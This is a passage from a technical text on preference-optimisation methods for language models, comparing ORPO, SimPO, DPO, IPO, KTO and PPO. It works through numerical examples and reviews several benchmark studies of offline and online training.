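SFT on chosen responses can also make rejected responses more likely. *ORPO* (Hong, Lee and Thorne, 2024) reports this for a small language model trained to imitate only the chosen responses in a dialogue dataset. The probabilities of chosen and rejected responses rose together, and at times the rejected ones were more likely than the chosen ones. The two kinds of response share a topic and a conversational format, and the imitation loss has no term that lowers the probability of unwanted responses.

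Their method, odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO), adds such a penalty to SFT, so that one stage teaches both the format and the preference. It starts from the average log-probability per token, and converts this back into a number p between 0 and 1:

p(y) = exp( log π(y) / number of tokens )

odds(y) = p(y) / (1 − p(y))

loss = −log p(chosen) − λ log σ( log( odds(chosen) / odds(rejected) ) )

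The first term is the ordinary imitation loss. The second, weighted by λ, penalises the policy when the rejected response has the higher odds.

Applying this to the worked pair requires the lengths of the responses. Say the chosen one has 40 tokens and the rejected one 60.

| | Log-probability | Tokens | Average per token | p | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | −39 | 40 | −0.975 | 0.377 | 0.61 |
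| Rejected | −41 | 60 | −0.683 | 0.505 | 1.02 |

The odds ratio is 0.59, its logarithm is −0.52, and −log σ(−0.52) is about 0.99. The imitation term is 0.975. With λ = 0.1, the total is 0.975 + 0.099 = 1.07, so most of the loss comes from imitation.

Hong and colleagues interpret odds of k as meaning that the model is k times more likely to produce the response than not, but this does not hold for averaged probabilities. The rejected response has odds of about 1, yet the policy has a probability of only e^(−41) of writing exactly those 60 tokens.

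Hong and colleagues use odds instead of a plain ratio of probabilities because odds require a milder contrast. Suppose p for the chosen response is 0.8 and the log ratio has to reach 3. Then p for the rejected response has to fall to 0.17 with odds, but to 0.04 with a plain ratio. They argue that such strong suppression is risky in a model that is still learning the basic format, because it can make the text degenerate.

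ORPO's main settings are λ and the learning rate, and it has no β. Hong and colleagues used a λ of 0.1 for Mistral 7B, 0.2 for Llama 2 7B and 0.25 for the smaller Phi-2. Because ORPO has no reference policy, it needs two forward passes for each pair, while DPO needs four.

ORPO can do without a separate SFT stage, but later experiments suggest that it performs better with one. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, ran SFT first and then trained on the odds-ratio term alone. This worked much better than the original recipe and brought ORPO roughly level with DPO. They point out that the odds-ratio term already rewards a higher probability for the chosen response, which may make the separate imitation term redundant. Multiplying the log odds by a tunable β improved the results further. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024),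 in *SimPO*, also got better results from ORPO when they started it from an SFT model.

### SimPO: average log-probability as the reward

In the worked pair, DPO's implicit reward is already higher for the chosen response (0.1) than for the rejected one (−0.3), but the average in the table above is higher for the rejected response (−0.683) than for the chosen one (−0.975). Meng and colleagues found the same mismatch in almost half of the training pairs that a DPO-trained model's implicit reward had ranked correctly. They regard this as a flaw in DPO, because the trained model doesn't use the reference policy when it generates text.

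Simple preference optimisation (SimPO) therefore uses the average log-probability itself as the reward:

loss = −log σ( β × average(chosen) − β × average(rejected) − γ )

The target margin γ is the amount by which the chosen response's score is required to exceed the rejected one's. With β = 2 and γ = 1, the worked pair gives 2 × (−0.975) − 2 × (−0.683) − 1 = −1.58, and the loss is about 1.77, compared with 0.51 under DPO. The σ factor that scales the update is 0.83 under SimPO and 0.40 under DPO, so the pair counts as a serious error under SimPO but as mostly settled under DPO.

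It is debatable whether the pair is an error. Meng and colleagues say that the average log-probability approximates the metric that guides generation, and some decoding methods do rank candidate responses by it. Ordinary sampling, however, follows total probability. The total log-probability is −39 for the chosen response and −41 for the rejected one, so the policy is about seven times as likely to produce the chosen response.

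Averaging is more clearly justified by its effect on length. Every extra token lowers a response's total log-probability, so if the reward were the total, a policy could rank a long chosen response above a short rejected one only by inflating the probabilities of long text. When Meng and colleagues removed the averaging, the model produced long, repetitive responses. The correlation between a response's length and its average log-probability was 0.82 without averaging in the loss, 0.34 with it, and 0.59 for DPO. DPO divides by the reference policy's probability, which is also low for long responses, and this cancels part of the effect.

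Gorbatovski and colleagues note that SimPO can be read as having a uniform reference policy, one that gives every token the same probability. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, such a policy's average log-probability is −10.8 for every response, regardless of length, so it cancels when the loss subtracts one average from the other. DPO's reference policy does not cancel, and Meng and colleagues show that it acts as a separate margin for each pair, equal to β times the chosen response's log-probability under the reference policy minus the rejected response's. For the worked pair that margin is 0.1 × (−40 + 38), or −0.2. SimPO replaces these varying margins with one constant, γ.

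SimPO's loss keeps falling after the gap between the chosen and rejected responses exceeds the margin γ, so the margin doesn't limit the gap as IPO's target does. Raising γ made the model rank more held-out pairs correctly, but its responses got better at first and then worse.

Meng and colleagues recommend a β of 2 to 2.5 and a γ of 0.5 to 1.5, though one of their later runs used a β of 10 and a γ of 3. These values of β look much larger than DPO's 0.1 because they multiply a per-token average. For a 40-token response, a β of 2 amounts to 0.05 per token. Meng and colleagues also searched for the best learning rate for every method, and warn that earlier work may have underestimated how much this tuning matters.

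### What limits drift without a reference policy

IPO and KTO, like DPO, compare the policy with the reference policy at every update. ORPO's imitation term also partly constrains the policy, but it pulls the policy towards the chosen responses in the dataset, regardless of where the policy started. The two-stage version of ORPO drops that term. Gorbatovski and colleagues say that β in the two-stage version still limits the size of updates, although nothing in the loss pulls the policy towards its starting point.

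SimPO's loss contains no restraint of either kind, and Meng and colleagues acknowledge that in principle a model could reach a low loss while its responses degenerate. They credit three practical factors with preventing this: a small learning rate, training data that covers many subjects, and large models' general ability to learn new things without forgetting old ones. They measured a fairly small KL divergence from the starting model, and a higher β made it smaller. However, they measured it on chosen responses from a preference dataset, which could miss changes in the text the policy itself generates.

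SimPO's results show how much can depend on the learning rate. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 Instruct model scored 78.5% on GSM8K before SimPO training. It scored 77.0% after training with a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ and 57.4% with twice that rate, though the higher rate gave better results on chat benchmarks. The 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model lost almost nothing at any rate tested, so a rate that is safe for one model may not be safe for another. Adding an imitation term to SimPO recovered part of Llama's lost mathematical ability but removed much of the improvement in chat.

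### Requirements of the five methods

Dropping the reference policy saves less memory than one might expect. In Meng and colleagues' test, SimPO used about 10% less memory and took about 20% less time than a standard DPO implementation. Developers using DPO can also unload the reference policy before training if they first compute its log-probabilities for the stored responses, which never change.

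The same letter can stand for different settings in the table. PPO's λ, for instance, is unrelated to KTO's two λs or to ORPO's λ, and SimPO's β does not multiply a KL penalty.

| Method | Data needed | Reference model | Fresh sampling | Models in memory | Main settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Preference pairs for the reward model, then prompts alone | Yes | Yes | 4 | β, ε, λ, learning rate |
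| DPO | Preference pairs | Yes | No | 2, or 1 with reference values computed beforehand | β, learning rate |
| KTO | Single responses marked good or bad | Yes | No | 2 | β, λ_D, λ_U, learning rate |
| ORPO | Preference pairs | No | No | 1 | λ, learning rate |
| SimPO | Preference pairs | No | No | 1 | β, γ, learning rate |

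## Comparisons of offline training losses

DPO, IPO, KTO, ORPO and SimPO are offline losses, which train a model on a fixed set of stored responses. They are easy to compare because developers can swap one for another without changing the data. In 2024, Meng and colleagues compared nine offline losses and reported that their own, SimPO, performed best. Two larger studies followed in 2026. In one, DPO, IPO, ORPO and SimPO performed similarly after careful tuning. In the other, SimPO was the worst for a small model and apparently the best for a larger one.

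### SimPO's results in 2024

Meng and colleagues started from two versions of both Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, one they had trained with SFT on public chat data and the developer's released "Instruct" version. For the Instruct models, they made new preference pairs by having each model write five responses to every prompt in UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, and using the ranking model PairRM to pick the best and worst.

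SimPO had the highest length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark, in all four cases. The table gives the Llama 3 Instruct results in per cent. The last column comes from a second round, in which ArmoRM, a stronger reward model, picked the pairs.

| Loss | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | GSM8K | AlpacaEval 2, ArmoRM pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 26.0 | 22.3 | 68.7 | 26.0 |
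| SimPO | 44.7 | 33.8 | 50.7 | 53.7 |
| DPO | 40.3 | 32.6 | 49.8 | 48.2 |
| IPO | 35.6 | 30.5 | 58.2 | 46.8 |
| KTO | 33.1 | 26.4 | 57.0 | 34.1 |
| ORPO | 28.5 | 25.8 | 64.6 | 38.1 |

DPO gained 7.9 points from the better ArmoRM pairs, more than the 4.4 points gained by switching from DPO to SimPO on the original pairs. With the new pairs, ORPO also overtook KTO at the bottom of the ranking.

SimPO's remaining lead in the second round depends on the correction for length. Before that correction, SimPO and DPO each won 47.5% of comparisons. SimPO's responses were about 11% shorter, and the correction turned the tie into a 5.5-point lead. On Arena-Hard, a second chat benchmark, the two methods' 95% confidence intervals overlapped in the first round, so their order is uncertain.

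SimPO also had some support from human judges. Training the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 with SimPO raised it from 36th to 25th place on Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by users' votes, and in September 2024 the SimPO version ranked first among models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. However, the rise in rank compares the model only with its version before SimPO training, not with a version trained by DPO.

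### What the chat benchmarks measure

In AlpacaEval 2, the trained model and OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo each answer 805 questions, and GPT-4 Turbo judges which answer to each question is better. AI judges tend to favour long answers, so the length-controlled win rate estimates how often the model would win if its answers were as long as its opponent's. Arena-Hard has 500 technical problems. GPT-4 Turbo is again the judge, but the opponent is an earlier version of GPT-4. The version of Arena-Hard that Meng and colleagues used does not correct for length.

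Correcting for length can reverse a ranking. Meng and colleagues also trained Mistral Instruct with CPO, a loss that combines imitation with a preference term that is not averaged over length. Its answers were almost 50% longer than SimPO's. CPO beat DPO on the raw win rate, by 28.8% to 24.9%, but lost on the length-controlled win rate, by 23.8% to 26.8%. On Arena-Hard, CPO ranked first of the nine losses.

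A judge can also reward layout and detail while missing errors. Meng and colleagues present a SimPO-trained model's answer about the language of Argentina as better formatted and more detailed than GPT-4 Turbo's. The answer lists three features of Argentine Spanish under separate headings, but one is partly wrong. It gives "sh" as a pronunciation of "c" and "z", when Argentines use that sound for "ll" and "y".

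GSM8K, where a program checks the final answers, gives a very different ranking. With five worked examples in the prompt, Llama 3 Instruct scored 18 points lower after SimPO training and 19 points lower after DPO, the two losses with the highest win rates. ORPO, which had the lowest win rate of the five, kept the most mathematical ability, and Meng and colleagues attribute this to its imitation term. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, the score instead rose from 51.7% to 59.0% with DPO and 60.7% with SimPO.

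### Tuning each loss separately

Gorbatovski and colleagues compared eight losses, including DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO but not KTO. They tried at least six values of β for each, usually with several learning rates, and compared the best results.

The two-stage version of ORPO that Gorbatovski and colleagues tested shows how much a training recipe can affect a loss's ranking. With the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, it reached a length-controlled win rate of 24.1% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 14.8% for the original recipe and 23.4% for DPO from the same SFT model. Its lead over DPO is smaller than the measurement error, and DPO was ahead on Arena-Hard. When Gorbatovski and colleagues kept the imitation term in the second stage, ORPO scored only 13.4%. Meng and colleagues had also started from an SFT model and kept the imitation term, so their result may understate what the odds-ratio term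 can do.

In the main comparison, Gorbatovski and colleagues first ran SFT on about 208,000 chat examples and then trained on about 61,000 UltraFeedback pairs. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 for the 8-billion-parameter model. The last column averages the win rates from the three best combinations of settings, which reduces the influence of one lucky run.

| Loss | Type | Best result | Average of best three |
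|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO (two-stage) | Pairwise | 28.3% | 25.7% |
| IPO | Pairwise | 28.2% | 27.1% |
| SimPO | Pairwise | 27.7% | 27.0% |
| DPO | Pairwise | 26.8% | 26.2% |
| NCA | Pointwise | 23.2% | 22.5% |
| Cal-DPO | Pointwise | 23.2% | 22.8% |
| APO-Zero | Pointwise | 23.2% | 22.5% |
| ASFT | Pointwise | 20.8% | 20.3% |

The top four methods are within 1.5 points of one another. ORPO has the best single result but the lowest three-run average of the four, so its first place is weak evidence that it outperforms the other three.

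The losses differed even less when the task was summarising Reddit posts. GPT-4o compared a 3-billion-parameter model's summaries of 500 posts with reference summaries. The SFT model won 35.6% of the comparisons. Each of the eight losses raised this by more than 50 points, to 87.2% for ASFT and between 90.2% and 92.6% for the other seven. With 500 posts, a difference of two points could easily be due to chance.

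The tuned settings help explain why DPO and IPO perform so similarly. DPO's best β for the 8-billion-parameter model was 0.003. At that value, the chosen response's log-probability would have to rise by about 1,000 nats relative to the rejected one's before the preference probability implied by DPO reached 95%. IPO's best setting put its target for the same change at 500 nats. While the policy is far from both values, the gradient of each loss with respect to this difference is nearly constant. IPO's fixed target and DPO's flattening curve, which distinguish the two losses in theory, then have little effect on training.

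### Pairwise and pointwise losses

The larger gap in the table is between two types of loss. A pairwise loss depends only on the difference between the chosen and rejected responses' scores. A pointwise loss has separate terms that push the chosen response's score up and the rejected one's down. ASFT, the simplest of the pointwise group, is

loss = −log σ(s(chosen)) − log σ(−s(rejected))

where s is the log odds that ORPO also uses.

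Pairwise losses averaged 5.1 points more than pointwise ones at 8 billion parameters. Eight methods can be divided into two groups of four in 70 ways, and no other division gives the first group so large an advantage, so the probability of this result by chance is 1 in 70, or 0.014. Mistral 7B showed the same separation. With a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the two groups' length-controlled win rates differed by only half a point on average.

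Mathematics tests with checkable answers, which need no AI judge, also support the finding, though the gap is smaller. For the 14-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5, average accuracy over six test sets was between 31.5% and 32.8% with the four pairwise losses and about 31% with the pointwise ones. The 7-billion-parameter version showed no clear separation. Gorbatovski and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by putting the scoring formula from another method, AlphaPO, into both types of loss. At 14 billion parameters, the pairwise version reached 31.6% and the pointwise version 29.2%.

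Their explanation concerns what they call prompt-specific bias, meaning that both responses to a prompt may score high, or both low, regardless of which is better. If the chosen response scores 3 and the rejected one 2, a pairwise loss of −log σ(3 − 2) is 0.31. The ASFT loss is 2.18, nearly all of it because the rejected response has a positive score. Lowering both scores by 2.5 leaves the pairwise loss at 0.31 but cuts the ASFT loss to 0.95, although the ranking has not improved.

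Pointwise training therefore encourages a model to remove the bias as well as rank the responses. Gorbatovski and colleagues argue that removing the bias takes up capacity the model could use for harder pairs. On an easy task the model has enough capacity for both, and on a very hard one it has too little for removing the bias to make a difference, so they expect a gap only at intermediate difficulty.

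They tested the idea on tiny neural networks that ranked artificial responses, and repeated each experiment 1,000 times. When they added a constant to both scores for half the prompts, pairwise losses ranked responses more accurately in networks with three hidden units. The advantage disappeared in networks with more than four hidden units. Without the added constant, the two types of loss performed equally well at every network size.

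This shows that the mechanism can produce such a gap, but the evidence that it does so in language models is weaker. Gorbatovski and colleagues have no independent measure of how difficult a real task is for a given model. They rely largely on where the gap appeared to infer that chat training was of intermediate difficulty for the 8-billion-parameter model and too hard for the 3-billion-parameter one.

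KTO also has separate terms for good and bad responses, but unlike the four pointwise losses, it has a moving reference point, so results for those losses may not apply to it.

### Twenty variants on school mathematics

*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) reports about 240 training runs on Qwen 2.5 Instruct models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. Li trained the models on GSM8K's training problems, with preference pairs made from their own solutions, and measured their accuracy on the test problems.

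One part of the study compared 20 losses, including DPO, on the 1.5-billion-parameter model, with five runs of each. Because making 19 comparisons with DPO raises the odds that some loss will look better by chance, Li required a p-value below 0.05/19, or 0.0026, instead of the usual 0.05. By that standard, no loss scored significantly higher than DPO's average of 49.8%, and SimPO scored significantly lower, at 38.2%.

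This does not show that the other losses are equal to DPO. ORPO averaged 53.9%, 4.1 points higher than DPO, with a p-value of 0.013. Li states that five runs are enough to detect a one-point difference, but ORPO's lead was four times that and still missed the significance threshold. The runs were also less independent than they appear. Because of a software bug, changing the random seed did not change the order of the training data, and 12 of the 20 losses finished with exactly the same training loss in all five runs.

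Li also compared the main methods at several model sizes. The 1.5-billion-parameter results below are averages of three runs after Li fixed the bug.

| Training | 1.5B | 7B, strict matching | 7B, flexible matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 54.4% | 76.4% | 80.3% |
| IPO | 52.2% | 81.4% | 83.1% |
| KTO | 51.2% | 80.2% | 82.5% |
| DPO | 49.1% | 83.9% | 85.0% |
| SimPO | 38.7% | 85.8% | 81.0% |

Under strict matching, which requires the answer in a set format, SimPO goes from last place at 1.5 billion parameters to first at 7 billion. Under flexible matching, which accepts other formats, DPO is first at 7 billion and SimPO is fourth of five. Li agrees that formatting causes much of the reversal. Each method also has effectively only one run at this size, because the bug made repeated runs identical and Li did not redo them.

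SimPO's poor result on the small model may be due to Li's settings, a β of 0.1 and a margin γ of 0.5. Meng and colleagues recommend a β of 2 to 2.5. To satisfy the margin at Li's settings, the chosen response's average log-probability per token must exceed the rejected one's by 0.5/0.1, or 5 nats, so each chosen token would have to be about 150 times as likely as a rejected one on average. With β = 2 and γ = 1, the required gap is 0.5 nats, a factor of 1.6. When Gorbatovski and colleagues tuned SimPO on mathematics with Qwen 2.5, the best β was 20, and the 7-billion-parameter model scored 78.9% on GSM8K, compared with 83.0% for DPO. Li's experiment therefore doesn't show how much of SimPO's poor result came from the model's size and how much from an unsuitable β.

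The choice of method also had little effect outside the training task. At 1.5 billion parameters, five methods that differed by 19.3 points on GSM8K were within 0.54 points on the harder MATH problems. Li concludes that the choice of loss changes scores by about one point and model size by about 50. The effect of size mostly reflects ability the models had before this training, when the 7-billion-parameter model scored 75.8% and the smallest scored 19.6%.

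Li's study also tests online training, in which the policy learns from fresh responses, but only on the two smallest models. One version of GRPO scored 58.0% on the 1.5-billion-parameter model, higher than every offline method. It took about 2.8 hours of processor time, compared with 0.23 for SFT and 0.33 for DPO. On the 0.5-billion-parameter model, it scored 32.5%, slightly below DPO's 34.0%. Two other versions of GRPO scored only 39.6% and 5.2% on the 1.5-billion-parameter model, so online training was not reliably better.

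### Why the rankings disagree

The hyperparameter values that a study tries can favour some losses over others. Meng and colleagues tried no β below 0.01 for DPO, although the best values that Gorbatovski and colleagues found for DPO in chat training were between 0.003 and 0.01. Meng and colleagues searched learning rates from 3 × 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ for every loss. That range may be too narrow for KTO, whose developers recommend 2 to 10 times DPO's learning rate.

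In their most similar experiments, both studies applied SFT on public chat data to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, then trained it on UltraFeedback. Meng and colleagues reported length-controlled win rates of 22.0% for SimPO and 18.2% for DPO, while Gorbatovski and colleagues reported 27.7% and 26.8%. The gap shrank from 3.8 points to less than 1, and DPO scored higher in the later study than SimPO had in the earlier one. Tuning may not account for the whole change, because the later study also used a newer version of Llama and different SFT settings.

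The starting model and the preference pairs also affect the results. DPO lowered Llama 3 Instruct's GSM8K score by 19 points when the pairs came from general chat, but it improved Li's models when the pairs came from mathematics problems. Lahlou, Abubaker and Hacid (2024), in *PORT*, trained the 11-billion-parameter Falcon2 on correct solution steps paired with copies in which they had randomly changed the digits. After tuning each method separately, they measured GSM8K accuracy of 58.9% for DPO, 56.4% for IPO, 55.4% for ORPO and 54.6% for KTO. SFT alone gave 55.4%. The labels in these pairs are almost never wrong, and KTO's developers expected DPO to do better under that condition. The test has 1,319 problems, so DPO's lead over IPO could be chance, while its lead over KTO is less likely to be.

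Any ranking compiled from published scores mixes all these differences, so first place for SimPO or ORPO is weak evidence that the loss itself is better. Dropping the reference policy is not clearly an advantage either. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which DPO consistently beat two other variants that had no reference policy. Gorbatovski and colleagues found no consistent difference between the best results with and without one. When the settings were poor, quality tended to drop less for losses with a reference policy, which helps developers who cannot run a long search.

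## Comparisons of training on fresh and on stored responses

Two large studies from 2024 found that PPO generally beats DPO, but PPO's lead could have come from its reinforcement learning updates, its separate reward model or its use of fresh responses. Experiments that change fewer of these at a time suggest that fresh responses, labelled by a reward model, account for much of the advantage in chat and summarisation. Reinforcement learning itself may matter more for programming, where PPO kept a large lead.

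### PPO against DPO

Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, trained Tülu 2, a 13-billion-parameter chat model built on Llama 2, with DPO and with PPO on each of five preference datasets. DPO and PPO's reward model used the same pairs. PPO's average score across 11 benchmarks was higher for every dataset, by a mean of 0.7 points. A repeat with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 gave a similar result, 64.9 for PPO and 64.1 for DPO.

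PPO led by 2.9 points in coding and 1.3 in reasoning, while DPO led by 2.5 points in truthfulness. PPO was also 2.3 points ahead in safety, but almost all of that lead came from one dataset, users' votes from Chatbot Arena. Training on those votes lowered the safety score from 91.8 to 67.3 with DPO and to 79.4 with PPO. On the other four datasets, the two methods' safety scores were within a point of each other.

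The choice of data mattered more than the choice of method. Across 14 datasets, DPO's average score ranged from 51.5 with a later set of Chatbot Arena votes to 61.0 with UltraFeedback. The model had scored 56.8 before preference training, so training on some datasets made it worse. Comparing the best dataset with the worst exaggerates the effect of data, but the effect was still larger than that of method between two reasonable datasets of equal size. Switching from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of human judgements on helpfulness and harmlessness, to UltraFeedback added 3.2 points with DPO, while switching from DPO to PPO on UltraFeedback added 1.2.

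Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on HH-RLHF. A reward model not used in training gave the SFT model an average score of 0.532, DPO 0.611 and PPO 0.718. In direct comparisons, GPT-4 judged PPO's response better 42% of the time and DPO's 30%, and called the rest ties.

PPO's results depended heavily on its settings. After SFT, a 34-billion-parameter Code Llama model solved 38.6% of the introductory problems in APPS, a set of programming exercises, within five attempts. A basic version of PPO cut this to 18.0%, so a study that used only that version would have concluded that PPO does harm. Xu and colleagues raised the score to 44.4% by normalising the advantages, using much larger batches and slowly updating the reference policy towards the policy being trained.

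### Online and iterative DPO

The DPO loss works on any preference pairs, including responses the policy has just written. In iterative DPO, the current policy writes several responses to each prompt, a reward model labels them, and DPO trains on the resulting pairs. The updated policy then writes the responses for the next round, and in Xu and colleagues' version it also becomes the new reference policy. Online DPO repeats this cycle for every batch.

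| Method | Update | Responses | Separate reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | DPO loss | Stored | No |
| Iterative DPO | DPO loss | Fresh each round | Yes |
| Online DPO | DPO loss | Fresh each batch | Yes |
| PPO | Reinforcement learning | Fresh each batch | Yes |

Online DPO and PPO differ mainly in how they update the model, so comparing them tests whether reinforcement learning is necessary. Comparing online DPO with ordinary DPO tests the combined effect of using fresh responses and a reward model.

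On HH-RLHF, iterative DPO scored 0.678, which closes about 63% of the gap between DPO and PPO. When GPT-4 compared their responses with the dataset's own chosen responses, however, DPO and iterative DPO each won 55% of comparisons, and iterative DPO lost slightly more often than DPO. On SafeRLHF, a dataset with separate labels for safety and helpfulness, four rounds of iterative DPO made 99.9% of responses safe, compared with 99.5% for PPO. But PPO's responses were much more helpful, scoring 1.69 compared with −2.96 for iterative DPO.

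*Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, 2024) compared online DPO with PPO on artificial tasks in which the true reward depended only on a response's length. When the shortest responses earned the most, online DPO learned faster than PPO or offline DPO and ended with a better policy. A model can therefore benefit from fresh responses without reinforcement learning. Tajwar and colleagues suggest that contrasting good and bad fresh responses gives a stronger and less noisy signal than PPO's update, but they do not expect online DPO to do best in every case.

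They also separated the effect of fresh sampling from that of the negative gradient, their term for the part of an update that makes bad responses less likely. PPO and DPO both have a negative gradient, while training only to imitate the better response does not. Each helped on its own, and combining fresh sampling with a negative gradient worked best. DPO's negative gradient may partly explain why it is competitive with PPO even on stored responses.

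The strongest evidence for reinforcement learning comes from programming. The labels came from test cases, so errors in a learned reward model cannot explain the results. On CodeContests, a set of competition problems, the 34-billion-parameter model wrote 1,000 programs per problem and submitted ten. It solved 15.2% of the problems after SFT, 22.4% after PPO and 3.2% after iterative DPO. After ordinary DPO, it solved none and produced many meaningless snippets of code.

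It's less clear that the update caused this difference. On APPS, where iterative DPO also did worse than SFT, some of its pairs were not entirely fresh. The model made five attempts at each problem, and if all five failed, Xu and colleagues used a correct solution from the dataset as the chosen response. For the hardest problems, the chosen responses were therefore programs that the model might never have written itself.

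### One loss, two sources of responses

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, used the IPO loss for both online and offline training to keep the update the same. Their policies had 770 million parameters. An 11-billion-parameter model replaced human raters, labelling the stored pairs and later grading the trained policies. Offline training used the stored pairs directly. For online training, the researchers first fitted a preference model to the same pairs, then used it to label fresh responses.

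Online training reached a higher peak win rate on all four datasets and generally won more often at the same KL divergence from the starting model. The gap was largest for summarisation and helpfulness. Tang and colleagues tried several settings for offline training and only one for online training, so a lack of tuning is unlikely to explain the offline results.

One possible explanation is coverage, meaning how well the training data represents the responses the policy might give. An online run covers more because the policy keeps changing and writes new kinds of response. To test this explanation, Tang and colleagues saved every pair from an online run and trained a new policy on the same pairs in random order. Keeping the original order would have reproduced the online run exactly. Training on the shuffled pairs gave little improvement over ordinary offline training on three of the four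 datasets.

This experiment also bears on the reward model's role, because the shuffled pairs kept the preference model's labels. Those labels and wider coverage were not enough, because the shuffled run presented responses at the wrong time. In an online run, the policy trains on responses it is currently likely to write, so each update acts on its present strengths and mistakes. The match between the responses and the current policy does not have to be exact, since a small amount of shuffling did no harm.

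Tang and colleagues also trained a policy offline on pairs of responses from the fully trained online policy, which wrote much better responses than the SFT model they started from. The new policy improved only slightly on the SFT model. Pairs worked better when at least one response came from the SFT model. A developer who has to use stored data may therefore gain more from responses that resemble the model's own than from the best responses available.

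Xu and colleagues saw a related effect with DPO on SafeRLHF. When DPO started from a model trained on a different instruction dataset, only 55.4% of the resulting model's responses were safe. Adding SFT on SafeRLHF's safe responses before DPO raised the figure to 71.8%. The extra SFT also taught safe behaviour directly, so the closer match between model and data may explain only part of the gain.

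### Why a separate reward model might help

Fresh responses contain no new information about what people want, because the reward model that labels them learned from the same pairs that DPO uses and can only lose information from those pairs. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) proved in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that online and offline training have the same optimal policies under idealised conditions. The main condition is that the policy and the reward model can express the same set of reward functions. If it holds, the result does not depend on how many pairs there are or which responses they cover.

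To explain why online training nevertheless does better in practice, Swamy and colleagues propose that judging responses is easier to learn than generating them. A reward model may learn a fairly simple rule for good summaries from a limited number of pairs. Reinforcement learning then has to search only the policies that are optimal under some simple rule, whereas DPO searches every policy the network can represent. This explanation predicts that online training will have a smaller advantage on tasks where writing a good response is no harder than recognising one.

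Swamy and colleagues investigated this on Reddit summarisation, using the DPO loss for both online and offline training so that a difference between optimisers could not affect the comparison. Their evidence suggests that three rival explanations are incomplete: that online training regularises better towards the reference policy, that fresh sampling makes the computation easier, and that a reward model can use a wider range of data than a policy can. They favour the explanation based on judging but say the other factors are hard to rule out.

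Some of Tang and colleagues' measurements fit this idea. Their preference models predicted the judge's choices more accurately than policies of the same size did, much as Huang and colleagues' reward models had outperformed DPO policies. But the online policies wrote better responses than the offline policies, even though they ranked no more than about half of the stored pairs correctly, compared with 60% to 70% for the offline policies.

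A separate reward model can also help when the policy is unable to express the true rewards. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, constructed an example with three responses, A, B and C, whose true rewards are 2, 3 and 1. The policy has a single adjustable number θ, and it gives the responses probabilities in the ratio

e^θ : e^(−θ) : 1

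At θ = 0 all three responses are equally likely and the average reward is 2. Raising θ makes A more likely and B less likely. If most of the data compares A with C, DPO raises θ to fit the preference for A, even though B is the best response. The average reward falls to 1.88 at θ = 0.5. A reward model with a separate number for each response could learn all three rewards, and reinforcement learning would then lower θ, which increases the average reward to 2.20 at θ = −0.5.

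Gopalan and colleagues show that DPO can fail in this way even with unlimited, correctly labelled data that includes every pair of responses. But the advantage of the two-stage method assumes that its reward model is accurate, which may not be true in practice.

If the reward model were the main source of PPO's advantage, a better one should help a great deal. Ivison and colleagues tested this by replacing PPO's 13-billion-parameter reward model with one of 70 billion parameters. When used to choose the best of 16 responses, the larger model improved on the SFT model's average score by 10.3 points, compared with 5.8 for the smaller one. When used as the reward for PPO, it raised the average only from 62.2 to 62.8. Most of that gain came from GSM8K, where accuracy rose from 53% to 58%.

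The larger reward model was more useful when the training prompts suited the task. Developers can choose such prompts for PPO because they need no labels. With prompts from GSM8K's training set, PPO raised accuracy from 46% before preference training to 62%. The smaller reward model did worse on mathematics prompts than on the UltraFeedback prompts it was trained on, probably because its scores were unreliable on prompts unlike its training data.

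### When stored responses are enough

Fresh sampling matters most when the starting model rarely writes the best responses. In a second artificial task, Tajwar and colleagues rewarded responses for being close to the average length in the dataset, which the model already produced often. Using fresher responses made little difference to PPO, and offline DPO did about as well as online DPO. Even simply imitating the preferred responses was enough.

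The Chatbot Arena data in Tang and colleagues' study may be a more realistic example. On this data, offline training on the shuffled pairs came close to the online result. When they replaced IPO with a loss that only trains the policy to imitate the better response of each pair, ordinary stored data worked about as well as fresh responses, but not on the other datasets they tested with that loss. The gap between online and offline training narrowed only slowly as policies grew to 11 billion parameters.

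A theorem that Raheja and Pochhi credit to Song and colleagues also favours online methods, since it requires much broader data coverage for offline ones. In Li's 2026 comparison of GRPO with DPO, the better method varied with model size. None of these experiments used a policy larger than 34 billion parameters, so they don't show how large the advantage of online training is for the biggest models.

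### What fresh responses cost

Ivison and colleagues trained a 13-billion-parameter model with DPO on about 61,000 UltraFeedback pairs in nine hours. PPO took three days on 256 of Google's TPU v3 processors, after about ten hours of reward model training, or roughly nine times as long in total. The difference in processor time may be larger, because some of their runs used only 128 processors and they do not specify which number DPO used.

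Generating responses took up more than 95% of PPO's training time. Online DPO would save memory because it doesn't need a value model, but it still has to generate responses, so it would be much faster only if it needed fewer of them. Iterative DPO uses the same amount of compute to generate each response, but it is simpler to run because developers can generate and label a whole round of responses before training starts.

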